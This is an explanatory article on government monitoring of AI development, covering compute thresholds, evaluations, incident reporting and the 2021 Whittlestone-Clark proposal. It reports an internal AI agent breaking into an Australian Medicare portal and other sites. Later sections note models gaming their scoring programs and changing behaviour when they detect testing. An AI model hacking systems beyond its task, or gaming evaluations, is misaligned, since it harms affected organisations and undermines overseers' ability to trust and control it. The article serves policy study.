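# Government capacity to monitor AI development: proposals, institutions and results

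## What governments can and cannot see of AI development

Government monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) means finding out what AI systems can do, who is building them and what effects they have, often enough that officials notice changes. It requires repeating measurements, such as a model's score on a programming test, and getting the results to policymakers. States have long done this for inflation, road traffic and disease. They start from a weaker position with AI because a small number of companies do the most advanced work, much of it on their own computers months before any customer sees a product. A 2026 case in Australia showed how weak that position can be, even when the event takes place on a government server.

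### The Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent at OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was working on a question about public medical spending. (An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.) According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It had found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password, which let it read parts of internal program files, list other files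 and write a small test file. OpenAI says it found no sign of access to patient records. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), the government also believes that no personal data got out.

Nobody, including OpenAI, knew about the breach for up to 54 days. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI did not notify Australia until 29 days later, on 10 September, when it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent.

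Only the 29-day delay is clearly a case of a developer keeping a government waiting. The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about that delay, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that he also said the investigation would examine why the government's systems had missed the breach. Better monitoring of the server might well have raised an alarm in June. It would probably not have shown whose agent had come in, what its task was, or whether the same thing was happening elsewhere (Medicare turned out to be one of at least four Australian government sites involved). That information was in OpenAI's logs.

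### The life of a model

The companies at issue build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The Australian government's documents define the term in much the same way, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). A model at the frontier two years ago is ordinary today, so any official list of frontier models goes out of date quickly.

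A developer begins with pre-training. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training program adjusts them so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in enormous amounts of text. This can occupy tens of thousands of specialised chips for months. In post-training, the developer makes the model useful by training it on worked examples, on people's ratings of its answers, and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to success. Many of those tasks now involve browsing the web or running code, so a model can act on the outside world before its training is over and before anyone has decided to sell it.

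In the next stage, staff use the model internally, sometimes for weeks or months before its release, and some models are never released. The agent in the Medicare case was one of OpenAI's internal agents and lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models, and MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* quotes the company describing the model mainly responsible as "a highly capable, internal-only research model". A developer can release a model by selling access over the internet while keeping the model on its own machines, or by publishing the parameters for anyone to download, after which it cannot withdraw them. In either case, developers continue to update their models after release, and users connect them to new tools.

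Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. For language models there is a handy approximation:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the compute, *N* the number of parameters at work on each piece of text, and *D* the number of pieces (tokens, which are words or parts of words) in the training data. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and about four to work out the correction. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can calculate this figure before training starts, and an outsider can estimate it from the number of chips and the running time. This is why several laws use compute thresholds to decide which models they cover. But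 compute measures only what goes into training, so two models with the same total can differ a good deal in what they can do.

Learning what a model can do requires an evaluation, which gives the model a set of tasks under fixed conditions and scores the results. OpenAI has described an evaluation of its model GPT‑5.6 Sol by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. The institute built a simulated computer network, told the agents which parts they were allowed to attack and asked them to retrieve a "flag", a hidden piece of data that proves a successful break-in. It gave them live internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. It also switched off the classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, because it wanted to measure the model's underlying capability rather than its safeguards.

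An evaluation result holds for one version of a model in one set-up, and a poor score may only mean that the testers gave the model poor tools. More fundamentally, evaluations cannot show what a model has done outside the test, so governments also need reports of events. A test in May could have established that an OpenAI model was able to break into a badly defended portal, but not that one did so on 19 June.

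### Four routes to the government

Officials learn about AI development in four ways: they read public sources, obtain information with a developer's consent, demand it under a law, or pay someone to take measurements.

Open sources include research papers, benchmark scores, company accounts, chip sales, satellite pictures of data centres, press reports and any product on sale. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments rely on this kind of material and seek no more access than an ordinary customer has. Companies cannot withdraw that access. Open sources can also reveal things a company would rather keep quiet. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents had swarmed over a wiki, only after Reuters had published the story, and that employees had known for weeks. Transluce, a research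 laboratory that evaluates AI, traced agents to US government websites through its own investigation. It found a crude and unsuccessful attack on a Department of Education site, and further activity on sites of the Justice and Commerce departments and of five states. But Transluce could not firmly tie all of this to OpenAI, as The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* noted. Outsiders can find traces of agents' activity, but they often need the developer to confirm whose agents they were. An ordinary customer also could not have tested the agent that entered the Medicare portal, because it was not for sale.

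Voluntary agreements can give governments deeper access. No customer could have run UK AISI's test with the classifiers off, for example. But the developer decides which version to hand over, when, and for how long the arrangement lasts. Incident reporting has also been voluntary. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* observed of the Australian case that disclosing a breach by an AI agent has been entirely at the companies' discretion. OpenAI said in a statement carried by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that there was no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that turns up in training, evaluation and deployment. By 25 September OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations, including some governments, and it generally withholds their names when it thinks they need protection. A government that has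 not been notified cannot easily tell whether its systems are unaffected or whether OpenAI has not yet got to them. Anthropic, a rival developer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that it had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. This offers some reassurance, but the committee was relying on Anthropic's account of its own search.

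Compulsory disclosure removes developers' choice about whether to share information. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the Medicare case. His government plans a law that would require frontier developers to report incidents rapidly and allow independent checks of their models, with penalties for those that refuse. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a duty to report. According to Infobae, the official announcement set no deadlines and did not define what counts as a model being out of control.

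A duty to report is also limited because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Such a law might have removed most of the 29 days in the Medicare case but none of the 54. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg made the wider point in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that agents had done these things largely without their makers knowing in real time. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian committee that the company now monitors its models live during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use, and that this had allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. If his account is right, requiring developers to monitor their own models matters at least as much as requiring them to report. The Australian plan would do some of both, since it would also require security controls at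 every stage of development.

Contracted measurement, in which a government pays a university, company or nonprofit to do the work, differs from the other three in that it provides skill and labour but does not itself provide access. A contractor testing a public product sees what any customer sees, and can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees or the law requires it. But a great deal of public evidence goes unexamined because nobody in government has the time or training to examine it, and contractors could do that work. A ministry could have commissioned Transluce's search of government websites, for example.

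What each route can yield depends on how far along the model is.

| Stage | Open sources | Voluntary agreement | Compelled disclosure | Contracted measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Chip purchases, new data centres, published research; seldom the training run itself | Advance notice, sometimes an early version to test | The existence and size of a run, security measures, incidents the developer has noticed | Estimates of compute and cost |
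| Internal use | Leaks, and traces that agents leave on other people's websites | Tests of unreleased models; incident reports when the developer sees fit | Incident reports to a deadline; access for testers, where the law provides for it | Searches for such traces; little else without the developer's consent |
| Release | Company documents, benchmark scores, trials of the product | Test results from before release, with safeguards on or off | Documentation and risk assessments in a set form | Independent tests of the product on sale |
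| After release | Surveys of use, press reports of harm | Usage data that the developer chooses to share | Reports of serious incidents, answers to official questions | Repeated tests and surveys over several years |

Open sources are at their weakest in the row for internal use, and both the Medicare and the Hugging Face agents belong there.

### Observatories, evaluators and regulators

Public bodies that deal with AI have names like "institute", "office" and "centre", which give little idea of what they are allowed to do. One type, the observatory, counts the sector's papers, firms, investment and users, and publishes the figures so that a ministry can compare one year or one country with another. A national statistics office does similar work, but it can usually oblige firms to fill in its forms, while most AI observatories rely on information that is already public.

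An evaluator tests particular models. To test an unreleased model, or one without its safeguards, it needs the developer's consent or a legal right of access. If the results are bad, the evaluator can only report them.

A regulator, like a factory inspectorate, can demand documents, order a company to fix a problem and punish it for refusing. But its effectiveness is limited by the information it has, and unless it has its own technical staff, it must get its findings from an evaluator or from the companies.

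One organisation can do two of these jobs, which adds to the confusion. Press accounts of the Australian plan disagree about who would do what. Computertrends reports that the new regulator would carry out the model evaluations itself. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* cites officials who give that work to the existing AI Safety Institute, inside the industry department, and leave the penalties to the regulator. Developers may be franker with testers who cannot fine them, but testers without powers depend on the developers' goodwill or a regulator's help. Neither account identifies the people who would do the testing, and the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked: "Where are those people in the plan?"

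The main public bodies and their changes of name, by date:

- **December 2018:** the European Commission launches AI Watch, an observatory.
- **November 2023:** the United Kingdom and the United States each announce an AI Safety Institute, to work as evaluators.
- **January 2024:** the European Commission establishes the EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
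- **February 2024:** Japan opens its AI Safety Institute.
- **November 2024:** an international network of such institutes holds its first meeting.
- **February 2025:** the British institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- **June 2025:** the American institute becomes CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- **Autumn 2026:** CAISI becomes CAISSI.
- **2027:** Australia plans to bring in its AI safety legislation.

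## The 2021 proposal by Whittlestone and Clark

AI Watch was the only body in that list that existed on 31 August 2021, when Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced the working paper by Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark. Whittlestone was a researcher at the centre. Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic and had been policy director at OpenAI. Public debate at the time was mostly about rules. VentureBeat's *An outline for government regulation of AI*, published the same week, discussed the paper alongside the EU's draft AI regulation, public registers of algorithms in Amsterdam and Helsinki, and two stalled bills in the US Congress. Whittlestone and Clark focused instead on what a government would need to know before it could write or enforce such rules.

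### Why governments were surprised

Whittlestone and Clark start from four cases in which companies had put AI into use before officials were ready: face recognition sold by firms such as Clearview AI, faked videos, biased vision and language systems, and recommendation systems that may radicalise viewers. Governments usually respond by convening expert panels, which Whittlestone and Clark consider too ad hoc and too slow. They concede in a footnote that a panel can be the best method when very little is known or a field has just changed rapidly, but a government without continuous data may not notice when it needs one.

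Whittlestone and Clark answer the objections that AI is too opaque to measure and too unpredictable to prepare for. On opacity, they reply that researchers already compare their systems on shared tests, such as the photograph collection ImageNet, and publish so openly that anyone can count and sort the papers. On unpredictability, they point out that the technologies causing trouble in 2021 had been in development for well over a decade. They also cite scaling laws, which are regularities in how a model's performance improves with more compute, data and parameters. This last argument is weaker than the others, because a scaling law can forecast how well a language model will predict text but not when a model will be able to break into a server. Whittlestone and Clark claimed only a "high-level indication" of future capabilities.

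### From measurement to monitoring

Whittlestone and Clark define measurement as gathering information that reduces our expected uncertainty about something. So an official should begin with a question she cannot answer, then look for a test, or pay for one if none exists. Even a precise test is useless if its result could not change anyone's estimate. Monitoring repeats such measurements over time, and a government that monitors several things can compare their trends. For example, if AI tools for attacking computers were improving much faster than tools for defending them, the government could spend more on defending computers.

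Whittlestone and Clark want governments to monitor both AI systems already in use and new capabilities still in research. For systems in use, officials would look at bias, robustness (whether a system still works when conditions change) and possible misuse. For new capabilities, they would follow publications, test scores, and inputs such as computing power, data and money. Some of the most informative measures combine several sources. For example, the image-recognition test ImageNet has harder variants, one made up of naturally confusing photographs and another of drawings, sculptures and other renditions. If scores rise on the original but stay flat on the variants, vision systems are improving at the test faster than they are becoming reliable. Robotics had no comparable benchmark. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon ran an annual contest for robots that picked items off shelves. Whittlestone and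 Clark understand that the company dropped it because progress was disappointing. A government might have had reason to keep it going, since slow progress is also useful to know about.

They list six uses for the results:

- checking that systems conform to regulation, and still conform after their developers update them;
- ranking products by a trait such as fairness or energy efficiency, so that buyers can choose and companies compete;
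- making impact assessments more rigorous, and keeping industry from designing the assessments it must pass;
- comparing a country's strengths in AI with those of others;
- directing research money, for instance to fields with many papers and little progress;
- giving early warning, partly by watching where developers use large amounts of compute.

Unlike the other uses, rankings can affect companies' behaviour even if officials make no decision. Whittlestone and Clark say openly that they want the information to give governments influence as well as knowledge.

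### The face recognition tests

Their model case comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement. In 2018, a university project called Gender Shades showed that commercial face-analysis systems worked less well for some combinations of gender and skin type, and IBM updated its system in response. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) then tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. The photographs were police mugshots and pictures from border crossings and applications for visas and immigration benefits.

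A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers, compares two lists and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold chosen by the operator, the system treats the two photographs as the same person. It can go wrong in two ways:

*False match rate* = pairs of different people scoring at or above the threshold ÷ all pairs of different people

*False non-match rate* = pairs of the same person scoring below the threshold ÷ all pairs of the same person

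Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Nearly all real systems apply one threshold to everybody, so NIST held each algorithm's threshold fixed and calculated both rates for each group. Many academic studies fix the false match rate instead, which hides the differences NIST was looking for.

False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the good-quality application photographs, false matches were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans, though several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men. Some algorithms for searching large databases had no detectable gap in false matches. The importance of these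 differences depends on how the software is used. Someone unlocking a phone can try again after a false non-match, but a false match in a search for visa fraud could lead to an accusation against the wrong person.

Whittlestone and Clark present Gender Shades and the NIST report as two periodic audits and propose that governments do such work continuously. An agency would have to use the same photographs and the same rule for setting the threshold each time, report the same kinds of error rate, test each new version of an algorithm, and publish the results by date. Gender Shades and the NIST report could not have formed such a series, because they measured different things. Grother and colleagues complain that people widely cited Gender Shades, which tested whether software could tell a face's gender, as evidence about recognising individuals.

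NIST was closer to monitoring than the 2021 paper suggests. Since 2017 it had reported demographic differences about once a month, using smaller sets of photographs. It later published the results as a standing table, *FRTE Demographics*, which gives each algorithm's submission date, its false match rates for the best- and worst-served groups, and the ratio between them. The threshold is set so that each algorithm makes 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. Developers may enter a new version every four months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016).

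Whittlestone and Clark expected government programmes to be steadier than those of think tanks and companies, which can close or lose interest. NIST's record only partly supports this expectation. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported an interruption in the summer of 2025. The accuracy rankings were being updated again by January 2026, but in June 2026 the demographic table was still dated 5 March 2025.

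### Why the work should be in-house

Whittlestone and Clark give three reasons for a government to do a large part of the monitoring itself rather than pay a university to do it all. Officials who set the objectives themselves are more likely to get results that fit the decisions they face. The work also trains public servants to understand the technology and advise other departments. And a government that owns its datasets and tools can reuse them for a new question without going back to a supplier.

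Whittlestone and Clark propose that governments subcontract work that needs deeper technical expertise, such as reading research papers to judge a breakthrough in image generation. The government would define the task and keep the combined datasets, search tools and indexes, which they call core infrastructure.

Whittlestone and Clark also say the plan's most likely failure is that a government sets up a measurement body with no connection to policymakers. To avoid this, they recommend starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a question that a department already has.

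| What officials want to know | Pilot project |
|---|---|
| How to reduce harmful bias | Survey AI datasets to see whom they leave out, then pay for data to fill the gaps |
| How competitive the country is | Analyse publications and technical results by country |
| How fast a capability is advancing | Hold competitions, for example in finding flaws in vision systems |
| How to speed up commercial use | Fund better tests in commercially important fields |
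| How AI may change jobs | Track the use of AI for particular economic tasks |
| What harm AI is doing | Keep a national record of concrete cases |
| Which sectors are adopting AI | Count systems in use, or spending on them, by sector |
| Whom to regulate, and at what point | Track who controls talent, computing power and data |

The cheapest version of the proposal would give extra money to teams that already do similar work, and the most ambitious would create a new department. The paper does not include a budget, staff numbers or a draft law.

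### The footnote on access

All eight pilots could begin without confidential information from developers, as Whittlestone and Clark intended. In a footnote, they limit the government's access to what an ordinary customer would have, but they allow for a closer arrangement in security matters, where officials might use classified data or exchange confidential warnings with industry.

The NIST tests did not quite follow this rule. Developers had submitted the algorithms voluntarily, many as prototypes that were not necessarily on sale, and had agreed that NIST could publish the results. So the paper's main example of testing systems in use depended on the cooperation of companies, which had good reason to take part because a strong NIST result helps sell a product.

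Two years later, Whittlestone was asking for much more. In *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, Mulani and Whittlestone explain that developers used to disclose the compute and design of large models at release, but that OpenAI stopped doing so with GPT-4, citing competition and safety. They also expected the time between building a model and announcing it to grow as companies added safety checks. A government relying on public information would therefore learn less, and later. The 2021 early warning system was especially vulnerable to this because its estimates of compute came largely from published papers.

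Mulani and Whittlestone proposed that developers voluntarily send the British government a "training run report" on each of their largest models, ideally a month before training and again a month before release. Each report would give the amount of compute, the number and type of chips, their location, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. A policy manager and two technical experts could run the scheme. They argued that letting officials try the finished model would not be enough, because the government could not yet run some of the developers' tests, because using a model does not reveal facts such as the amount of compute used to train it, and because officials would need some information before the model was finished. They also warned that developers might avoid running tests whose results they would have to report, and suggested assurances about how officials would use the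 information.

Another reason the institutes that governments set up from late 2023 needed access was that they wanted to find dangerous abilities while a developer could still delay the release or improve the safeguards. Customers get a model only after the developer has decided to release it.

### Three predictions

Whittlestone and Clark end by predicting what will happen "over the coming years" if governments do not adopt the proposal. They claim only that "some version" of each prediction will come true, so anyone checking the predictions later must decide what counts as fulfilling them.

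1. Companies will exploit the lack of monitoring to deploy AI that has negative externalities (costs that fall on outsiders), and governments will lack the tools to deal with them. A case supports this only if the government failed to act because it lacked information or technical means. If it knew about the harm and chose to do nothing, the prediction gains no support.
2. The information gap between governments and companies will widen, deployments will take policymakers unpleasantly by surprise, and hurried, imprecise and uninformed laws will follow. These are separate claims. A nasty surprise followed by years without any law would confirm the middle one and count against the last.
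3. Others will fill the gap, most likely bodies funded by the private sector whose measurements serve narrow commercial interests. It is not enough to find that private evaluators exist. One would have to show who pays them and that the choice of tests favours the payers.

VentureBeat's report merged the last two predictions, which made hurried lawmaking appear to result from private funding, whereas in the paper it results from surprise. All three predictions apply only if governments fail to act. If a government built the monitoring system and was still surprised, that would be evidence against the proposal.

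### Does better information help?

NIST's experience gives some reason to doubt that it does. By 2019 the agency had spent two years giving developers data on demographic gaps to encourage them to reduce those gaps, and Grother and colleagues could say only that this may have worked in some cases. Nobody had formally specified how large a gap was tolerable for any use of biometrics, so no result could trigger a decision. The data did not settle the public argument either, because both sides could cite NIST accurately about different algorithms. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, published by the Security Industry Association, a trade body, used the same report to question claims of inherent bias, because the best algorithms had "undetectable" differences.

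Supporters of measurement often cite climate policy as an example. In *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*, Steinhardt calls the records of temperature and carbon dioxide the foundation of modern climate policy. But carbon dioxide levels have kept rising for more than sixty years, even though governments had the measurements.

The best reply is Clark's (2024) more modest claim, in *GPT2, Five Years On*, that good facts do not guarantee a sensible discussion but seem to be a prerequisite for one. The face recognition results seem useful in this way. Without them, an agency buying a system could not have known that one algorithm's gap was a hundredfold and another's too small to detect, and it could act on that knowledge without any new law. This supports the advice to begin with a department that has a decision to make, but gives less support to collecting data in the hope that someone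 will use it.

### Can rankings distort what they measure?

Companies care about their rankings. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reported Entrust's rise from 289th to 178th in a single category as news. This competition leads developers to work on whatever the ranking rewards. Grother and colleagues observed that developers in NIST's tests had a prime incentive to reduce false non-matches overall, although demographic differences were far larger in false matches.

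A ranking by fairness can also mislead. Suppose an algorithm wrongly matches 1 pair in 1,000,000 in the best-served group and 1 in 10,000 in the worst-served, a ratio of 100. If the developer lets the best-served group's rate rise to 1 in 100,000, the ratio falls to 10 and nobody is better off. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, argue more broadly that measurement shapes what it measures. They add that far more money and attention go to assessing AI systems before release than to their performance in the real world.

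An agency with its own staff can correct for some of this distortion. To counter the lopsided incentive, NIST planned to report accuracy in a way that would push developers towards equal false match rates. Its table now lists the best and worst rates next to the ratio, which would expose the trick just described. Developers submit finished algorithms and do not train them on NIST's photographs, and the four-month limit on entries makes it harder to tune an algorithm by trial and error. Distortion is therefore a good argument against using one fixed score, but a weaker one against public testing. These protections will be harder to copy for general-purpose models, which have no single task with a right answer, such as deciding whether two photographs show the same person.

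### Does it matter that Clark co-founded Anthropic?

AI developers could benefit from this proposal, because it offers governments ways to intervene with "a lighter touch than regulation" and leaves company secrets alone. The acknowledgements include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Clark has since opposed several stricter measures. In the 2024 essay he objected to licences for developing AI and warned that governments rarely give back powers they receive.

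Clark's support for government monitoring predates Anthropic. He recommended it in 2019, when he and his colleagues at OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2. The 2021 paper would put the core infrastructure in public hands, and its third prediction warns about measurement paid for by his own industry. Its evidence is also public, so readers can check the diagnosis without trusting either author. Clark's position in the industry matters more for what the proposal omits, above all any power to obtain information that a developer prefers to keep. But Whittlestone, who worked at a university, accepted the same limit and asked for more once developers became secretive. The omission looks more like a wrong guess about how open companies would remain than a favour to them, though Clark's interests may have played a part.

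### How the idea fared

Clark's next work on the subject, *Information Markets and AI Development* (2023), a chapter for an Oxford handbook, kept to public sources. Clark argued that most governments were becoming less able to understand AI just as companies began to deploy it widely. He described how researchers use shared tests to regulate themselves informally, and recommended that governments build systems to monitor AI publications and connect them to policymaking. He also acknowledged that the field's tests were losing relevance at an increasing rate. In July 2023, the idea appeared in a British study, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI*, which examined the gaps in monitoring that government was well placed to fill.

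By then, Clark was also working on a plan that gave private bodies a larger role. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) proposed that governments set the goals and license private regulators, whose services AI companies would have to buy. In the version published in winter 2026, they say that legislatures struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones, and that leaving the standards to industry takes decisions about values away from the public. Clark has called such markets a way to do monitoring. They are in slight tension with the 2021 warning about privately funded measurement, and much would depend on how strictly the government supervised the regulators it licensed.

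In his newsletter *Import AI 446*, Clark (2026) still held that "measurement unlocks policy". The successes he named included ImageNet, which came from academic researchers, and the nonprofit METR's chart of how long a task AI systems can complete. He had built measurement teams himself at Anthropic. He agreed with Steinhardt that the field still lacked good accounting of compute, cheap ways to test the most advanced agents, and audit tools that protect companies' confidential information. It was also short of people, because evaluating models carries less prestige than building them.

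## What a government monitor should measure

Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 list ranged from biased datasets to the control of computing power, too much for one office to follow closely. Six kinds of indicator are most directly relevant to frontier development.

| Indicator | What it tells a government | Who holds the data | How often it needs updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publications and benchmarks | Which fields are advancing, and who works in them | Anyone | Quarterly |
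| Training compute and chip stocks | Who could train a very large model, and roughly when | Developers, chip makers, owners of data centres | Before each large training run; quarterly for chips |
| Dangerous capabilities | Whether a model could help with, say, a cyberattack | Developers, and the testers they let in | With each new version, including unreleased ones |
| Length of task a model can complete | How fast the ability to work unaided is growing | Outside evaluators and developers | With each new frontier model |
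| Incidents | What models have done outside tests | Developers and victims | Within days |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Whether development is likely to speed up | Developers, almost alone | Monthly |

Which of these matter most depends on the decision a government expects to face. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers whether governments could still stop or slow the development of advanced AI if they came to think it too dangerous. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, and has also worked on plans for such a halt. He wants governments to track chips, because nobody can enforce a limit on training without knowing where large training runs could take place. He also wants them to track dangerous capabilities and incidents, so that they know when to act, and the automation of AI research, because a model that can do research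 may help to produce a more dangerous one. Finally, he wants them to follow progress in other countries. An employment ministry faces different decisions and would need other data, such as surveys of firms.

### Publications and benchmarks

The number of published papers has become a poor guide to the frontier since leading developers stopped describing how they build their models, but papers are still useful for tracking narrower topics. One is distributed training, in which small groups of chips in different places train one model together. Barnett worries that a developer could use it to stay under a limit on the size of any single site. Frontier companies and smaller groups still publish research on the technique, so a technically trained official could follow its progress by reading their papers.

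A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method. It lets officials compare developers with little effort, although developers can leave out their weak results. It stops being informative when the best models get nearly everything right, and its scores are misleading when the tasks have leaked into training data. In 2025 the usual test of programming ability was SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, after finding in its own audit that some of the tests rejected correct solutions and that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Because faulty tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, nobody could correct the scores without checking each problem.

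### Training compute

The approximation of six operations per parameter per token gives an official a quick first estimate. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data:

*C* ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If 20,000 chips each carry out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 52 days, the training run uses about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the threshold of 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act and below the threshold of 10²⁶ in the 2023 US executive order. An official could estimate this total from the hardware and the length of the run. Even if she were wrong about the chips' real speed by a factor of two, her estimate would still fall between the two thresholds. A rough estimate is therefore good enough unless a model is close to a threshold.

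The parameter count can cause a more serious error. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, and the formula should include only those. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters on each token, training it on the same data would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

The formula also leaves out much of what developers now do after pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at each task, which can take a great deal of compute. An outsider cannot work out how many attempts it made from the size of the model or the amount of training text. The formula excludes the compute used to run the model after training, too. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 400-billion-parameter model that generates a million tokens on one problem uses about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A customer who pays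 for a hundred such attempts and keeps the best one may get a much better answer without any change in the model's training compute.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. A government official who ranked the two models by training compute would have put GPT-4.5 first, although it was the older and weaker model.

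Better algorithms also make compute thresholds less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, a developer could match the model in the example with less than 10²⁵ FLOP after about 14 months, and at the high end after less than four. Legislators would have to lower the threshold at the same rate to keep covering the same capability, but the wide range of estimates shows that this rate is poorly known.

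METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work unaided, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. An official who monitored only compute would therefore have missed the change.

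OpenAI has proposed a different measure, according to thezvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #196*. The company published figures on how the perplexity of its pre-training had improved over time and suggested using them to pace development. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, and only the developer can supply it.

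Compute figures are still worth collecting because they are available before there is a finished model to test. They are more useful for deciding when to ask for more information than for estimating danger.

### Chip stocks

A government can count chips to learn who could carry out a large training run. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it afterwards takes only a few, so chip counts are much more useful for finding training than for finding use. Counting is feasible for now because a handful of factories make virtually all the most advanced AI chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power.

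The count misses chips that have no records, such as smuggled chips, which do not appear in sales data. Governments may also refuse to let anyone count the chips in military data centres, and the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. Barnett suggests checking the paperwork against satellite pictures and power supplies, and he would require future chips to prove their location in order to work. That requirement would control chips as well as measure them. A government that wanted only statistics could instead make it compulsory to report large stocks.

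### Dangerous capabilities

Officials care about compute largely because they want to know whether a model could help someone break into a power grid or make a pathogen. They can test models for those abilities directly.

UK AISI's cyber tests show how quickly estimates of AI progress can become outdated. The institute first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, then cut the figure to 4.7 months, and newer models exceeded both trends. Over a year, task length grows 2.8-fold at the slower rate and nearly 6-fold at the faster one. A ministry that had planned its computer defences around the first estimate would have had too little time to prepare them.

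Tests can also become too easy for the models they measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, meaning that it scored so well that the tests could no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. Even when a test is good, officials cannot easily convert a high score into a level of risk because, as Barnett points out, researchers have barely begun to work out how a given ability would lead to a given harm.

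Models also sometimes cheat, for example by exploiting the program that scores them instead of doing the task. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI reviewer read through GPT-5's reasoning during an evaluation and detected many such cases. Counting them as successes would have made the model look more capable than it was. The same review helped establish that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, which Chan and colleagues warn can hide misbehaviour. A government evaluator therefore needs the full record of what a model wrote and did, which a developer may be less willing to share than a score.

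### The length of task a model can complete

METR's best-known measure expresses a model's ability in human working time. Contractors with relevant skills attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve relating success to the human time:

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵝ)

Here *P* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the value of *t* at which the chance is one half. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

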